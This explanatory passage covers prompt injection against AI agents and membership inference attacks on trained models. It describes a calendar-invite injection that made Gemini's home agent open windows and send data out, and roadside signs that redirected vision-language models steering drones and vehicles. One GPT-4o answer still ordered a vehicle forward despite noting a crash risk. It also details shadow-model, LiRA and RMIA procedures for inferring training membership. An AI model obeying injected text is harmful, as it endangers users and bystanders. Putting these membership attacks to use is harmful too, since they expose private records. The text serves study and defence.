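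As a safeguard, Gemini divided work among specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only a coordinating model could launch them, and each agent's working text was private. But the calendar agent had to report its results to the coordinator, and those results included the event title. After the user's next ordinary reply, the coordinator launched the home agent, which opened the windows. In other demonstrations, the home agent switched on the boiler or the lights. On Android phones, the researchers also used this route to start a video call that showed the victim and to send an email's subject line to an outside server.

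The researchers filmed these attacks on their own accounts and devices but did not report how often the attacks worked. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, based on the possible damage and the effort required. They estimated that a combination of defences would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower, but did not test that combination.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links and improved its filters for injected instructions. Google said in a statement that it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check these changes, but it gave no success rates. It also called the attacks "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the videos.

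### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

A robot can pick up an injected instruction through its camera. Some experimental drones and vehicles choose their next action with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with readable instructions in view of such systems. These signs were really there and the models read them correctly, whereas a projected stop sign misleads a car about whether a sign is there.

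The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to query the same model and must know the task and the developer's instructions. A second language model suggests wordings, and an optimiser then searches for the combination of words and colours that works on a set of sample images. Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, an open-weight model. There were three tasks: choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing, driving, and finding a particular police car from the air. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images that the optimiser had not used:

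| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The figures without a sign matter because a model can make the same mistake when no sign is present. In the driving task, the sign raised InternVL's rate by 18 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 80. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better text recognition. If they are right, a model that reads road signs more accurately may also be easier to redirect.

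The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. On the sample images for the landing task, signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours misled GPT-4o 6% of the time. Well-chosen words misled it 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so passers-by who cannot read the language could miss the instruction.

The team then printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to go forward 4% of the time. The rate was 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with one beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%. These rates appear to count the models' answers to photographs, not collisions. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that the vehicle could crash if it moved forward, but still gave the command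 to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

In the closed-loop test, a simulated drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs when the sign was present. None of the experiments involved a commercial car or drone, and both models date from 2024. The main paper describes no response from either model's developer.

### Training models to ignore injected text

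Developers can train a model on examples of injected instructions and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate the attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attacker therefore succeeded on 0.21% of queries, and if attempts were independent, 100 of them would give a 19% chance of at least one success. OpenAI used GPT-Red for the test as well as for training, so an attacker with a different approach might do better.

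Any success rate therefore needs to be read together with the number of attempts it allows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on several models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
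|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, 9.2% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% succeeded against most others. For Fable 5.1, the risk was concentrated in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. In those tasks, 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding.

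Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 0.7% in 10 attempts and 1.0% in 15, the same as the published rates. The test thus measures the effect of repeated draws from a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who studied Fable 5.1's responses and rewrote the text after each failure could have a better chance on the fifteenth attempt than on the first.

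The measured success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts when the model was released. The later system card gives a rate of 4.8% for a test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. That test also let an older Claude model take over some requests, which may explain part of the increase.

Tests that allow more attempts have produced much higher success rates, although on older models and with different attacks. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported success rates of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 when the model operated a screen.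 In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a company that uses the same model for both jobs faces very different risks in each.

Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking it.

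An attacker can also make many attempts by sending one email to many people. If each outcome were independent, an email with a 0.1% success rate sent to 10,000 assistants would compromise about ten. But copies of the same model tend to respond to the same text in the same way, so most emails would fail nearly everywhere and a few could succeed against thousands of users.

### Filters

A filter can inspect text before the model reads it, or check an action before the system carries it out. Anthropic uses both in some products, so an attack on those products must use text that looks harmless and lead to an action that also looks harmless. In the 200-attempt test of Opus 4.6, added safeguards reduced the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. Such safeguards would slow an attacker but not stop a persistent one.

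Ordinary email is full of instructions, such as a request to send a file by Friday, so a filter that blocks every instruction would make an assistant useless. An attacker may get past a more permissive filter by rephrasing the instruction. The attacker can often open an account with the same service, test different wordings there and send the victim only one that works. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes a study in which human testers defeated all 12 defences they tried, and concludes that only attacks that adapt to a defence are a useful test of it.

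### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. In the Dual LLM design, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, one model plans and uses tools, while a second model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text. The first model never sees that text or the second model's output, which it refers to only by a label. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the model proposes actions, and a conventional program applies fixed rules to decide whether to carry them out.

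Gemini's private agents partly implemented this separation, but it failed because the coordinator received the calendar agent's output as readable text. If the result had been sealed, the coordinator could have displayed the list of meetings without processing the attacker's title. Rewording the title would not help the attacker, because the protection does not depend on recognising an attack. The attacker could still corrupt the content, for example by making the second model write a false summary.

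Separation is harder when the outside text should influence the action. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the email has to affect the plan. SC Media reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted either design.

Limiting permissions is simpler. Under the Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. An assistant that reads strangers' invitations, has access to private email and can open a home's windows has all three. If it lost control of the windows, no injection could make it open them, but neither could the user. A delivery robot or a self-driving car needs both to read signs and to move, so it cannot give up either ability.

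Burbano and colleagues similarly point out that authentication could limit a household assistant to orders from the people who live there, but a car on a public road must respond to a stranger holding a sign at roadworks. They suggest filters, further training and defences with mathematical guarantees, none of which they tested. They argue that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task.

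Asking the user to confirm consequential actions would have interrupted the attack on the windows, provided that ordinary software enforced the question so that the model could not skip it. An adapting attacker would then try to make the request look routine, or wait for a user who approves everything. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, because it leaves the user to stop the attack. Neither method suits a moving vehicle, because a car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres in the three seconds a passenger might need to read and answer a question.

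## Membership inference as a statistical hypothesis test

Unlike the attacks on cars and assistants, membership inference does not try to change what a system does. Its strongest methods come from statistics, and the first was applied to published averages years before anyone tried such methods on a neural network.

### Why membership can be a secret

The attacker must already have a record to test it, and learns from the test that the record belonged to a particular collection. This can reveal a diagnosis, as in the studies of rare diseases, or when a hospital has trained a model only on patients with one condition, for example to choose the dose of a drug.

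Membership inference differs from using a model to learn about people in general. Suppose a model shows that a visible trait often goes with a genetic risk. Anyone can then infer something about a person with that trait, whether or not that person's data was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that no developer of a useful model can prevent such inferences, so they measure only the extra risk that people take by letting a developer train on their data.

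People can use the same test to check whether a model was trained on their own data. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, mention artists who want to know whether an image generator learned from their work, and people who have asked a company to delete their data and want to check that its model no longer reflects it. Auditors also treat a successful test as a warning sign, because a model that reveals which records it was trained on may also leak the records themselves.

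### From DNA mixtures to published averages

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that someone who has a person's DNA profile can use a genetic study's published averages to tell whether that person was a participant. A typical study looked at hundreds of thousands of markers, places where people's DNA commonly differs, and published how frequent each variant was among the participants. Geneticists had assumed that pooling data hides the individuals in it.

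At marker j, let Y be the frequency of a variant in the person's own DNA, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people have two copies. Let M be its frequency in the mixture and Pop its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The test calculates

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

which is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the population. For someone who is not in the mixture, D should average about zero. Someone who is in it has pulled every frequency slightly towards their own variants, so D should average slightly more than zero.

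This pull is far too small to notice at a single marker, but over s independent markers the total pull grows in proportion to s, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √s. If a person shifts each marker by 0.03 standard deviations, the total over 50,000 markers shifts by 6.7 of its own standard deviations.

Homer and colleagues confirmed this with laboratory mixtures of known composition. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor they tested, with no false positives, even when a person supplied only about 0.1% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged some close relatives of a contributor. The test also depends on a well-matched reference population, because a difference in ancestry can shift many markers at once.

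According to the history by Gaucher, Linder and colleagues in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Sankararaman and colleagues reformulated membership inference as a hypothesis test in 2009 and derived the best possible test for averages published exactly. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan in 2014, and Dwork and colleagues in 2015, showed that publishing slightly inaccurate averages instead often fails as a defence. Their tracing attacks are robust, meaning they work against any sufficiently accurate release, however the publisher produced the errors.

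In a simple version, n people each have d independent measurements with a variance of 1. The publisher releases an estimate a of the average, which differs from the true population average μ by about α per measurement. To test a record z, the attacker multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results:

T = (a − μ) · (z − μ)

A non-member's record is independent of the errors in a, so T has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most about α√d. For members, T averages about d/n, because their own data helped to pull the sample's average away from μ. With 10,000 measurements on 100 people and an α of 0.2, T averages about 100 for members and has a standard deviation of at most about 20 for non-members, so the two means are at least about five standard deviations apart.

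The publisher cannot choose errors that cancel this signal, because that would require knowing μ. The errors have to be large enough to hide it, which happens when α approaches √d/n. In the example, √d/n is 1, as large as the natural variation between people, so the published averages would be of little use. The attacker needs to know μ or have enough other records from the same population to estimate it.

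### Shadow models

Nobody can write down a formula like T for a neural network, because its outputs depend on the training data in such a complicated way. Shokri and colleagues had the attacker learn the difference between members and non-members from examples instead:

1. The attacker obtains records that resemble the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on them, if possible with the same online service that produced the target. For these models, the attacker knows who the members are.
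3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains a further model, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart. It has a separate version for each class, since a classifier may be confident about one class and hesitant about another.
5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the output to the attack model.

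An attacker with no suitable records can generate some by querying the target. The attacker starts with a random record, changes a few entries at a time and keeps the changes that raise the target's confidence. This worked for shopping records, but Shokri and colleagues warn that it may fail for high-resolution images because there are too many possible images to search.

The researchers tested the attack on models built by Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services, without knowing what type of model the services used. Each model was trained on 10,000 records to sort shoppers by purchasing style. Half of the records tested were members, meaning they came from the model's training data. In the median class, the attack was right about 94% of the records it flagged as members for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's, and it missed very few members. With generated records in place of real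 ones, its accuracy against Google's model was still about 90%.

A second Google model predicted hospital patients' main procedure from data that included their diagnoses. More than 70% of flagged records were members for half of the 100 procedures, and more than 85% for over 20 of them. These percentages would be lower if fewer than half of the tested records were members, as is often the case outside a laboratory.

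The attack's strongest results came from inaccurate models. CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Against a CIFAR-100 classifier, at least 97% of the records that the attack flagged as training data were correctly flagged in the median class. But even the classifier with the most training data labelled only 20% of new images correctly, because it had largely memorized its training images (overfitting). This left open whether the attack would threaten a model that people might want to use.

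### The membership game and the best possible test

Researchers now usually define an attack's success through a game. In the version from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it. The challenger then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a new one from the same population. The attacker receives this record with its correct label, may query the model and draw more records from the population, and must then say whether the record was in the training set.

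Member and non-member records come from the same population, so the attacker cannot tell them apart by differences such as age or source, and any success rate above 50% must come from the model.

The attacker has to decide between two hypotheses. Under the first, the challenger trained the model on a random data set that included the record, and under the second, on one that did not. The likelihood ratio is

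Λ = p(model | record in) / p(model | record out)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), a test that flags a record when Λ exceeds a threshold has the highest possible TPR for its FPR.

A model that gives only three kinds of output can illustrate the lemma. "High" occurs for 10% of members and 1% of non-members, "medium" for 60% and 30%, and "low" for 30% and 69%. An attacker who accepts an FPR of at most 1% could flag every "high" output and find 10% of the members. Flagging a random thirtieth of the "medium" outputs would give the same FPR but find only 2% of the members. The best strategy is always to start with the outputs that have the highest ratio of member rate to non-member rate, which is 10 for "high" and 2 for "medium".

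Nobody can calculate Λ for a neural network, because it involves the probability that training produces one exact set of parameters out of a vast number. Carlini and colleagues replace the whole model with one number, its loss on the record. The lemma then guarantees the best test only among those that use this loss, and only if the attacker knows the loss's distribution under both hypotheses.

### Why a single loss threshold fails

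The loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. In 2018, Yeom and colleagues proposed an attack that flags every record whose loss is below a threshold. It needs one query per record and no shadow models.

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 model that labelled 92% of new images correctly, far more than the earlier targets did. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the attack was about 60% accurate. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as the most likely members, only 48% were members. The attack found no members at an FPR of 0.1% and did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

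At the other end of the scale, the attack correctly classified every image in the 1% with the highest loss as a non-member. This is expected, since a model rarely does badly on an image it has trained on. The loss threshold is therefore good at ruling out membership, but an attacker or auditor normally wants to confirm it.

A single loss threshold fails because some images are easy to classify. A clear photograph of an aeroplane has a very low loss whether or not the model trained on it. For an odd picture that the model would normally misclassify, even a moderately low loss can be strong evidence of membership. A single threshold wrongly ranks the aeroplane as the more likely member because its loss is lower.

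The 60% accuracy did not reveal this problem. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first can expose anyone.

### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), by Carlini and colleagues, estimates how a model's confidence in a particular record changes when that record is in its training data.

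1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples from the population, arranged so that half of the models train on the record and half do not.
2. The attacker notes each model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 1, and this conversion spreads them out, so that 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The results roughly follow a Gaussian, or bell curve.
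3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from those that did not. This takes only four numbers, two means and two variances.
4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

Suppose the scores average 5 with the record and 2 without it, and both variances are 1. These means correspond to confidences of about 99.3% and 88%. If the target's confidence is 0.99, its score is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. The likelihood ratio is

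Λ = exp(−(4.60 − 5)²/2) / exp(−(4.60 − 2)²/2) ≈ 0.92 / 0.034 ≈ 27

so the observed confidence is about 27 times as probable if the record is a member. This does not mean that the odds of membership are 27 to 1, because those also depend on how common members are.

The same confidence can be evidence against membership for an easier image. If the average score were 5.5 for models trained with the image and 5 for models trained without it, a score of 4.60 would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.72, which is weak evidence that the image is not a member. A loss threshold would classify both images the same way.

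The attacker must train new shadow models for any record that was not available when the old ones were trained. The offline version of LiRA avoids this by using only models trained without the record. It estimates how often a non-member would score at least as high as the target did. In the first example, 4.60 is 2.60 standard deviations above the non-member average, and the probability that a non-member would score this high is about 0.005. That is strong evidence of membership, but a test with an FPR of 0.1% would flag this record only if the target's confidence reached about 99.4%.

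The Gaussian curve also lets the attacker estimate very small probabilities. An attacker who only counts how many of N shadow models score higher cannot measure an FPR below 1/N, which is about 0.4% for 256 models. The curve gives estimates beyond the observed scores, but they are reliable only if the real distribution has the same shape far from its centre.

### What each ingredient added

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the two CIFAR collections and on WikiText-103, a collection of text on which they trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Each attack that needed shadow models had 256 of them. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%:

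| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | not tested |
| Best earlier result | 2.2% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On images, LiRA found nearly four times as many members as the best earlier attack, but on text the improvement was small. The tenfold improvement that Carlini and colleagues report is at even lower FPRs. At 0.001%, for example, LiRA found 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 members and the best earlier attacks found 0.1%. Those figures are less certain, because with about 25,000 non-members and ten repetitions, an FPR of 0.001% amounts to only two or three false positives in total.

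The researchers also built LiRA up from the loss threshold one step at a time. These are again TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%, on CIFAR-10:

| Steps so far | Online version | Offline version |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + a separate threshold for each record | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| + log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| + Gaussian likelihoods | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| + several queries per record | 8.4% | 7.1% |

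Without the separate thresholds, the conversion and the extra queries raised the TPR only to 0.1%, no better than chance. The contribution of each step also depended on the steps before it. The Gaussian likelihoods tripled the online result but added nothing offline, where the conversion had already produced most of the gain.

The extra queries help because developers often train image models on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture, and the model fits those copies too. Querying the mirror image as well as the original raised the TPR from 5.6% to 7.5%. Querying 18 versions raised it to 8.4%, and querying all 162 possible versions gave no further improvement.

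An outside attacker would not know exactly how the developer trained the target, but LiRA could still work without that knowledge. It did just as well when the shadow models' training data did not overlap with the target's, provided that both came from the same source. Using the wrong network design usually weakened the attack only slightly. In one test on models that someone else had trained, the TPR fell from 5% to 4%. Guessing wrongly which altered copies of the training examples the developer had used weakened the attack more.

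Overfitting only partly explains why models are vulnerable to membership inference. Overfitted models were generally more vulnerable, but some models with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA found. Among the CIFAR-10 models, the more accurate ones tended to leak more. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model protects privacy because it performs well on new data.

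The risk also varies between records. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 and measured how far apart the two sets of scores were. Images from another collection were somewhat easier to detect than ordinary ones, and deliberately mislabelled images were much easier. A model can infer the label of a typical image from thousands of similar ones, but it has to memorise a wrong label. By the same reasoning, a patient with a very unusual medical history may be at much greater risk than a TPR averaged over all patients suggests.

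### Comparing a record with the population

LiRA's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. A CIFAR model takes only six minutes to train, so training 256 takes about 26 hours on one machine, and the same models can be used to test every record in the collection. But for a large commercial model, training even a few shadow models may be infeasible. LiRA quickly becomes less effective as the number of shadow models falls below 64, because it can no longer estimate the spread of the scores reliably.

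In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024) designed a test, RMIA, that needs only an average from the shadow models, which they call reference models. RMIA divides the target model's confidence in the record by the reference models' average confidence in it. It then computes the same ratio for many other records from the population that are not in the training set, and counts how many have a lower ratio than the tested record.

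For example, if the target has a confidence of 0.99 in the tested record and the reference models average 0.90, the ratio is 1.10. A population record with figures of 0.70 and 0.68 has a lower ratio, 1.03. The membership score is the share of population records whose ratios are lower than the tested record's, and the attacker can require them to be lower by some minimum factor. Without a minimum factor, a threshold of 99.9% should produce an FPR of about 0.1%, since only one non-member in a thousand would have a higher ratio than that many others.

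Earlier tests mostly compared the record either with other records or across reference models. RMIA does both, which helps distinguish an unusual rise in confidence on the record from a target that is more confident than the reference models about everything. With a single reference model that had not trained on the record, RMIA's AUC on CIFAR-100 was at least 25% higher than LiRA's. It also found about ten times as many members at a threshold that flagged no non-members.

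Zarifzadeh and colleagues say that RMIA beats earlier attacks in every scenario they tried. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) later found a smaller gap. With four reference models on CIFAR-100, two of them trained on the record, RMIA identified 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and LiRA identified 3.7%. RMIA may therefore have a large advantage only when the attacker has just one or two reference models or cannot train any on the record.

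Niu and colleagues published their own test, PL-MIA, in September 2026. It combines LiRA's likelihood ratio with RMIA's comparisons. Unlike RMIA, the likelihood ratio takes into account that models trained on a record tend to give more similar outputs for it than other models do. PL-MIA subtracts a population record's log-likelihood ratio from that of the tested record and converts the difference into a p-value, the probability that a non-member would produce a difference at least that large.

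RMIA counts every win equally, however narrow, but PL-MIA gives each comparison the weight tan((0.5 − p)π) and averages the weights. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing, 0.1 contributes about 3, and 0.001 contributes about 318, so one comparison at 0.001 counts about as much as a hundred at 0.1. The formula also gives a threshold for any desired FPR without extra data. It assumes that the comparisons are independent. They are not, because they all involve the same tested record, but the actual FPR in the experiments still stayed below the intended one.

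With 254 reference models, including ones trained on the record, the TPRs at an FPR of 0.01% were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 3.3% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| RMIA | 4.4% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| PL-MIA | 4.5% | 16.8% | 7.1% |

CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten categories as CIFAR-10. Niu and colleagues report a relative improvement of "over 25%" at the threshold where the attack flags no non-members. At that threshold on CIFAR-100, the true positive rate (TPR) rose from 10.4% for RMIA to 13.2%. The threshold depends on the single highest-scoring non-member, so the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points between target models.

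Most of the gain over LiRA came from comparing with other records. At the same threshold on CIFAR-100, adding simple win-or-lose comparisons to LiRA's ratio raised the TPR from 7.6% to 12.8%, and the weighting formula added only another 0.4 percentage points. PL-MIA also needs many reference models. With four, it found only 0.01% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, no better than guessing, so an auditor with few reference models would do better with RMIA.

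### A test for image generators

These tests rely on a classifier's confidence in the correct label, but an image generator doesn't predict labels. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the network to predict what was added. To create a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

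Do and Alabi derived how a perfect noise predictor trained on a finite set of pictures would behave. In effect, it would reconstruct the original as a weighted average of the training pictures, with by far the most weight on those closest to the noisy input. If the original is a member and there is little noise, nearly all the weight falls on that picture and the reconstruction is almost exact. For a non-member, the reconstruction is usually some distance from the original.

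Earlier tests looked only at this distance, and a non-member surrounded by similar training pictures can deceive them. Do and Alabi illustrate this with a training set of just two numbers, −1 and 1. If the attacker tests 0, which is not a member, the weighted average is exactly 0 and the reconstruction looks perfect. Their test, DIME, therefore measures a total error with two parts:

error = (distance from the tested picture to the weighted average)² + spread of the training pictures around that average

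For the number 0, the first part is 0 and the second is 1, so the total shows that 0 is not a member. For a member with little noise, both parts are close to 0.

The attacker cannot see the training pictures but can estimate both parts from the model's answers. The size of the predicted noise indicates the distance, and the way the prediction changes when the attacker slightly alters the input indicates the spread. This takes between 2 and 31 queries and no shadow models. The table compares the TPR at an FPR of 1% with the best result from earlier tests, which used up to 30 queries:

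| Training images | Best earlier test | DIME, 2 queries | DIME, 31 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.0% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.0% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| STL10-U | 80.9% | 86.2% | 98.0% |
| CelebA | 12.9% | 11.6% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | 9.3% | 14.3% | 15.3% |

DIME with two queries beat the best earlier result on every collection except CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. These figures are not directly comparable with LiRA's 8.4%, because they were measured at a false-positive rate ten times as high and on a different kind of model.

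The near-perfect result on STL10-U came from a model trained on only 10,000 images, and the models for CIFAR and CelebA were trained on 25,000 to 30,000. A small training set is easier to memorise, so a commercial generator trained on far more images might leak much less about each one. The ImageNet model was larger, but its non-members came from ImageNetV2, a separate collection. Some of the attack's success on ImageNet could therefore reflect differences between the two collections, which the membership game is meant to exclude.

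DIME also requires grey-box access. The attacker submits a noisy picture, chooses a noise level and receives the raw noise prediction. A service that returns only finished pictures does not provide this prediction. Do and Alabi chose the noise level and the decision threshold using pictures whose membership they already knew. An artist who suspects that a company has copied a painting would rarely have such pictures for the company's model. DIME and all the earlier tests performed close to chance on CelebA models trained with differential privacy.

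## How far a positive result can be trusted

In tests by Carlini and colleagues, LiRA found 8.4% of the members of a CIFAR-10 training set at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. To judge how likely a flagged record is to be a member, one needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged records that are members. The PPV depends on the test's error rates and on how common members are among the records tested.

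### Base rates

Let π be the share of members among the records tested. Members that the test flags make up π·TPR of all the records, and non-members that it flags by mistake make up (1 − π)·FPR. The share of members among the flagged records is therefore

PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

With LiRA's rates and 100,000 tested records, this gives:

| Share of members (π) | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | PPV |
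|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 840 | 90 | 90% |
| 1% | 84 | 99 | 46% |

At a π of 1%, slightly more than half of positive results would be wrong. Most published evaluations use a π of 50%. For an attacker who tested all of a city's residents against one hospital's model, π might be far below 1%. For an artist with good reason to suspect a company of copying a particular painting, it might be above 50%.

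The same reasoning applies to a single likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, the target's confidence was 27 times as probable for a member as for a non-member. The chance of membership is 96% if π is 50%, but only 21% if π is 1%.

### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested how well LiRA's results hold up in conditions closer to real use. They assumed a strong attacker with 256 shadow models trained on data from the same source as the target model's. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of traffic signs, and shopping records.

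The team first trained ordinary models, much as Carlini and colleagues had done. It then added measures against overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and more varied alterations of the training images. Finally, it added transfer learning, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a large general collection and briefly trains it further on the new data.

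The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The two PPV columns assume a π of 1% and use thresholds aimed at two different FPRs:

| Training | TPR at 0.1% FPR | PPV at 0.1% FPR | PPV at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 51% | 95% |
| With measures against overfitting | 2.7% | 22% | 67% |
| With transfer learning as well | 0.5% | 5% | 49% |

These models' accuracy on new images rose with protection, from 93.6% to 94.1% with the measures against overfitting and to 97.0% with transfer learning. On CIFAR-100 and the shopping records, the measures against overfitting lowered accuracy by between one and two percentage points.

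On the traffic signs, there was almost no leakage to protect against. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 0.27% of members with ordinary training and 0.11% with transfer learning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The transfer-learning tests covered only the images from the final stage of training, so they do not measure how much a model leaks about the general dataset it was trained on first.

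### Thresholds borrowed from other models

Earlier evaluations usually set the threshold using the target model's own scores for known members and non-members. An outside attacker cannot do this without already knowing which records are members, which is what the test is meant to find out. Jebreel and colleagues therefore set each target's threshold to the median of those that suited the other 255 models.

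This made a large difference at an FPR of 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 non-members, so that rate allows 0.25 false positives, which in practice means none. A threshold chosen on the target itself gives a PPV of 100% for any π because the evaluator chose it to allow no false positives. With borrowed thresholds, some non-members were classified as members, and the PPV fell to the values in the last column of the table.

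Those values are averages over targets that differed widely. The standard deviation was 35 percentage points with the measures against overfitting and 45 with transfer learning. The formula shows how a single false positive can cause such differences. With the measures against overfitting, LiRA found about 0.22% of the members, or 56 images. If it flagged no non-members, its PPV was 100%, but one false positive would reduce the PPV at a π of 1% to about 36%. An attacker with one target cannot tell which of these situations applies.

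Borrowed thresholds worked less well on the better-trained models because the scores of members and non-members overlapped more, and the shape of the overlap varied from model to model. With the measures against overfitting, the average FPR was 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate. A simpler version of LiRA, which assumes the same variance for every record, stayed closer to that rate. Its PPV was 80% with the measures against overfitting and 59% with transfer learning, so a well-informed attacker could do somewhat better than the table suggests.

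### The loss ratio as a warning sign

A developer can roughly estimate the risk without training shadow models by dividing the model's average loss on new data by its average loss on the training data. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, these losses were 0.2272 and 0.0032, a ratio of 71. They correspond to typical confidences of about 80% on new images and 99.7% on training images. The measures against overfitting reduced the ratio to 1.9, mainly by making the model less confident about its training images.

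Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this difference. The ordinary model correctly labelled 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones, a gap of about six points. A correct label counts the same towards accuracy whether the model's confidence is 60% or 99.9%, but LiRA uses that confidence.

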